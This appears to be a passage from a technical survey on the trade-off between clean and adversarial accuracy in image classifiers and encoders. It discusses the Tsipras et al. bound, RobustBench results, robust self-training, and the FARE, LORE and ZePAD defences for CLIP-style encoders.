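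The benchmark's encoders had no adversarial training, and Schlarmann and colleagues didn't test FARE on clustering. Their zero-shot results are still a useful guide, because zero-shot classification resembles k-means with the embeddings of class names as fixed centroids. An encoder trained with FARE at 4/255 had a zero-shot accuracy on STL-10 of 96.0% on clean images and 74.4% under attack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 77.7% and 34.6%. But k-means has to find its own centroids, and its boundaries may run through the middle of a class, where even a small shift in an image's embedding changes its cluster.

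The FARE encoders are public, so testing this directly would be fairly easy. One would run k-means separately on clean embeddings from the original and hardened encoders, match clusters to classes once, and then attack each encoder through its own centroids within the same budget. Repeating the test on the hardened encoder with the original centroids would show whether existing clusterings still work after the encoder is replaced.

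## The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

Most of the defences so far made models less accurate on unaltered inputs. K-means lost a point or two at its default settings, and FARE trained at 4/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12 points across 13 datasets. With ALRDC, however, clean accuracy rose. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether such losses are unavoidable, mostly for classifiers that learn from labels.

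### How much supervised classifiers lose

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended classifiers, tested mainly with AutoAttack. In April 2026, its top model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this model first in June.

The undefended network in the ranking has a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of zero. The gap of about one point between its clean accuracy and the top model's is misleading, because the top model is a much larger network that was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The most robust model with the same architecture as the undefended network has a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 67.7%, and it was trained on 20 million synthetic images.

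*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of clean accuracy in 186 defended models. The table shows how many points lower, on average, defended models score on clean images than undefended ones.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Behind a similar architecture | Behind the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

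About half of the architecture matches are approximate. Bunzel also names MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with 75.3% robust accuracy. RobustBench has since lowered that figure to 73.1%, after an attack that estimates gradients through the part of the network that blocks them.

ProFeAT, which trains its encoder without labels, reached 87.6% clean and 52.0% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10. In the ranking, the same architecture trained with labels using TRADES scores 84.9% and 53.1%. Both results are far below the top entries, so most of the gap seems to come from larger networks, extra data and newer methods, not from labels.

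The ranking also includes ClusTR, a 2020 defence based on clustering. Its clean accuracy is 91.0%, and its robust accuracy is 0.0%.

### A model in which the trade-off is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

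A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of many is very reliable. With 784 weak features and $\eta=3/28$, or about 0.11, the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, about 0.21, can shift the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class. The same budget is far too small to change a strong feature from $1$ to $-1$.

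Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p=0.95$, the strong feature points to the wrong class in 5% of clean inputs, while the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that is 99% accurate is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of those cases.

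Under attack, the same kind of conflict occurs in 95% of inputs, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the clean conflicts, so it follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time and is right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. In the other 5%, both kinds of feature point to the wrong class, and a classifier that classified those inputs correctly would lose more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness.

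Giving up a little clean accuracy greatly raises the limit on robust accuracy. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier reaches the 95% limit by using only the strong feature. More data can't remove the limit, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

### Whether real images have this structure

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes lie too far apart to make a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy unavoidable. If images of different classes always differ by at least $2r$, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also perfectly robust to perturbations smaller than $r$. It does this by assigning each input to the class with the nearest possible image. Such a perturbation leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more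 than $r$ from every other, so the assigned class doesn't change.

They then measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between a test image and a training image of another class. On CIFAR-10 this distance was 0.22, and a budget of 8/255 requires about 0.06. On MNIST it was 0.81 for a budget of 0.1. The street-number dataset SVHN also met the required distance after they removed three duplicate or very noisy training images.

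The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. Two random inputs with 784 weak features nearly always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, and withstanding the attack requires a separation of only about 0.43. The classes still overlap, but a finite sample almost never contains two inputs close enough to reveal the overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances in a dataset don't prove separation in the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be too rare to matter on the test set, but that doesn't help a learner that must find the right rule from limited examples.

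A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 44% of attacked test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. Because the network could fit the training data robustly, much of its error on test images came from poor generalisation.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this problem. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. A real trade-off would eventually stop both figures from rising together, but these networks had evidently not reached that point.

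### More data, with or without labels

If poor generalisation causes the loss, more training data should help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses how much data this requires.

The additional data doesn't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled images and assigns labels to the unlabelled ones. A second classifier then trains robustly on both. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that this nearly removed the loss of clean accuracy in a toy problem. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proved that robust self-training removes the loss completely in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, the method gave better clean and robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training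 at every labelled training set size tested.

RobustBench lists a 2019 network trained with unlabelled images at 89.7% clean and 59.5% robust accuracy. Its scores are 5 and 6 points higher, respectively, than those of the TRADES network from the same year, even though the TRADES network is larger.

These results are consistent with those of Tsipras and colleagues, whose model with weak features has no solution that is both accurate and robust. The toy problem and linear regression do have such a solution, and unlabelled data helps the learner find it.

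### What carries over to clusters and embeddings

The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved applies to any rule that sorts inputs into two groups, even one learned without labels, since labels are used only to score the result. With the numbers above, the two class averages in their model are 1.8 apart along the strong feature and 6 apart along the weak features combined. If k-means placed its centers near these averages, it would assign inputs mainly by the weak features and be right on over 99% of clean inputs but under 1% of attacked ones.

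The reply from Yang and colleagues applies less well to clustering because it requires gaps between groups, and k-means boundaries can run through the middle of a class, especially when ten classes are divided into 856 clusters. Training cannot make every assignment near such a boundary stable unless the boundary moves.

Self-training also depends on labels. The ordinary classifier can label new images well because it has seen some true labels. A clustering can supply the labels instead, as in DynACL++, but more images won't necessarily correct its mistakes.

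An encoder's embeddings can't always stay both close to the original encoder's and stable under attack. Suppose the original encoder places image A at 0 and image B at 4, and an attacker can turn each image into the other. If the new encoder keeps A at 0 and B at 4, an attack moves each embedding by 4. FARE's loss is lowest when the encoder places both at 2. An attack then moves neither embedding, but both clean embeddings are 2 away from their original positions and no clustering can separate them. If the attacker can't make the two images identical, an encoder could in principle avoid this conflict.

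### LORE's limit on drift

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, added the limit on clean drift that FARE lacks. Their method minimises FARE's loss under a constraint:

$$\min_h\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|h(x+\delta)-h_0(x)\|^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2\le\rho\,\|h_0(x)\|^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the tolerance, and $h_0$ is again the original encoder. In the example with A and B, limiting the drift to 1 would put the embeddings at 1 and 3. They would remain distinct, but an attack could still swap them.

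To enforce the constraint, LORE adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda(x)\,\big(\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2-\rho\,\|h_0(x)\|^2\big)$$

A small network computes the multiplier $\lambda(x)$ from the image's original embedding. For each batch, LORE builds the perturbed images, updates the encoder five times and then updates the multiplier network once. The multiplier grows for images that have drifted beyond the tolerance and shrinks for those within it. A single multiplier for all images would limit only the average drift, and it gave lower robust accuracy. Even the network can't guarantee that every image stays within the tolerance.

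The usual tolerance of $\rho=0.1$ is loose because it applies to squared distances, so an embedding can move by up to 32% of its original length. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that the embedding's cosine similarity to any text then changes by at most $2\sqrt\rho$, or 0.63. Like FARE's bound, this is too wide to guarantee that the classification stays the same. The constraint also ignores where cluster boundaries lie, so an image near a boundary can still change cluster.

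Khodabandeh and colleagues trained ten encoders at 2/255 with different tolerances $\rho$. A larger $\rho$ raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. The results were better than those of FARE with a fixed penalty on drift. They show these results only as plots. The table shows the average accuracy of their main CLIP models over 13 datasets, in per cent. Each cell lists FARE's accuracy, then LORE's.

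| Training budget | ρ for LORE | Clean | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.1 | 60.0 / 60.5 | 17.0 / 20.8 | 1.8 / 3.0 |
| 2/255 | 0.1 | 54.1 / 57.0 | 26.7 / 29.6 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
| 4/255 | 0.1 | 44.7 / 50.2 | 30.1 / 35.0 | 18.2 / 22.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 31.0 / 41.2 | 23.8 / 31.9 | 18.0 / 24.2 |
| 10/255 | 0.2 | 28.0 / 41.2 | 22.2 / 30.3 | 17.1 / 22.5 |

LORE does better than FARE at every training budget, especially large ones, where FARE loses clean accuracy without becoming more robust. But even LORE trained at 4/255 is 14 points less accurate on clean images than the original CLIP, which scores 64.0%.

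The FARE models in this comparison may be weaker than they should be. Schlarmann and colleagues' own FARE encoder, trained at 1/255 on what appears to be the same version of CLIP, did almost exactly as well as LORE does in the top row.

The number of updates is another possible reason for LORE's advantage. LORE and FARE trained for the same number of epochs, but LORE updates its encoder five times per batch, and Khodabandeh and colleagues found that one update per batch gave worse results than three or five. They don't say whether FARE also received the extra updates. They report that LORE often reached a given robust accuracy in less training time, which suggests that additional computation isn't the whole explanation.

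The attacks targeted the finished zero-shot classifier and used the true labels, with two AutoAttack methods run for 100 iterations each. A gradient-free attack lowered accuracy less, so there is no sign that LORE's robustness comes only from masked gradients.

The benefit of LORE's constraint is clearest on the smaller of the two DINOv2 encoders. With $\rho=0.05$ and training at 4/255, LORE reached 77.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.2% for FARE, while robust accuracy at 4/255 was about 30% for both.

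### A defence that claims no clean loss

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, from February 2026, proposes ZePAD, a method meant to improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. It combines three encoders. The defender fine-tunes two public pre-trained encoders on labeled, perturbed images and trains the third with SimCLR on clean images from the downstream task.

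Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD averages their predicted probabilities. If a classifier gives its preferred class a probability of $m$, its weight is proportional to

$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

A classifier with $m=0.9$ counts six times as much as one with $m=0.5$. The clean encoder is expected to be more confident on clean images, and the fine-tuned encoders on perturbed ones. In one test, replacing a plain average with this weighting raised robust accuracy only from 75.8% to 77.7%.

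The largest reported gains in clean accuracy come from an unequal comparison. With encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, average clean accuracy on SVHN rose from 65.2% to 94.4%. But the baseline used a frozen encoder that had not been trained on street numbers, while ZePAD includes an encoder trained on them. In an experiment on animal photographs, ZePAD's clean accuracy was 91.7%. Without the clean encoder it was 84.5%, slightly below the undefended baseline of 85.0%. The paper doesn't report the clean encoder's accuracy on its own, which is needed to tell whether the defence reduces clean accuracy.

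The claim that clean accuracy doesn't fall does not always hold when the public encoders already suit the task. When the encoders were both pre-trained and tested on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points, but four of the eleven encoders lost accuracy, one by 3.8 points. In another test on CIFAR-10, with ten different pairs of public encoders, all ten lost accuracy, by 1.9 points on average.

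The main attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator on a public encoder without knowing the later task. With a budget of 10/255, it reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.4% without the defence and 78.3% with it. In the tests that the paper calls white-box, the attacker knows both public encoders and their pre-training data. The paper reports no attack through the complete system, including the fine-tuned encoders, the clean encoder and the weighting, so none of its attacks was adaptive by the definition used here.

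Combining encoders alone gave much of the protection. In the experiment on animal photographs, robust accuracy was 35.5% for the baseline, 59.4% for the three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% for the full method. As with Ke's voting networks, the other models may have outvoted the attacked one.

An attacker who knew about the clean encoder could exploit the weighting. Suppose a perturbation makes that encoder's classifier 99% confident in the wrong class, while the other two give the right class a probability of 60%. The clean encoder then gets 73% of the weight, and the wrong class wins easily. Such a perturbation should be easy to find because the clean encoder has had no adversarial training.

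Combining a robust model with an accurate one can still work. On RobustBench, MixedNUTS, which mixes an ordinary classifier with a robust one, has a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 69.7%, measured with an adaptive form of AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the top-ranked model's, and its robust accuracy is 4 points lower. ZePAD would need a similar test.

### Perturbed images as extra training data

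Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on different numbers of images and found this effect mainly on MNIST. With few images, the perturbed copies train the network to ignore changes that don't matter. The benefit shrank with more images, and on the full datasets clean accuracy fell as the perturbations allowed in training grew larger.

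Some methods use perturbed images only to improve performance on clean data. In 2020, Ho and Vasconcelos added adversarial examples to contrastive learning to make the matching task harder, which improved several existing methods. In 2021, Hsu and colleagues generated adversarial examples for unsupervised models, using an estimate of mutual information to measure similarity without labels. Retraining on these examples improved image reconstruction and representation learning.

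These methods aim for better performance on ordinary inputs, so they can use any perturbations that make useful training examples, choose whatever budget helps most, and keep clean images in the training data. A defence has to withstand the worst perturbation an attacker can find within a budget set by the threat, even if training at that budget lowers clean accuracy.
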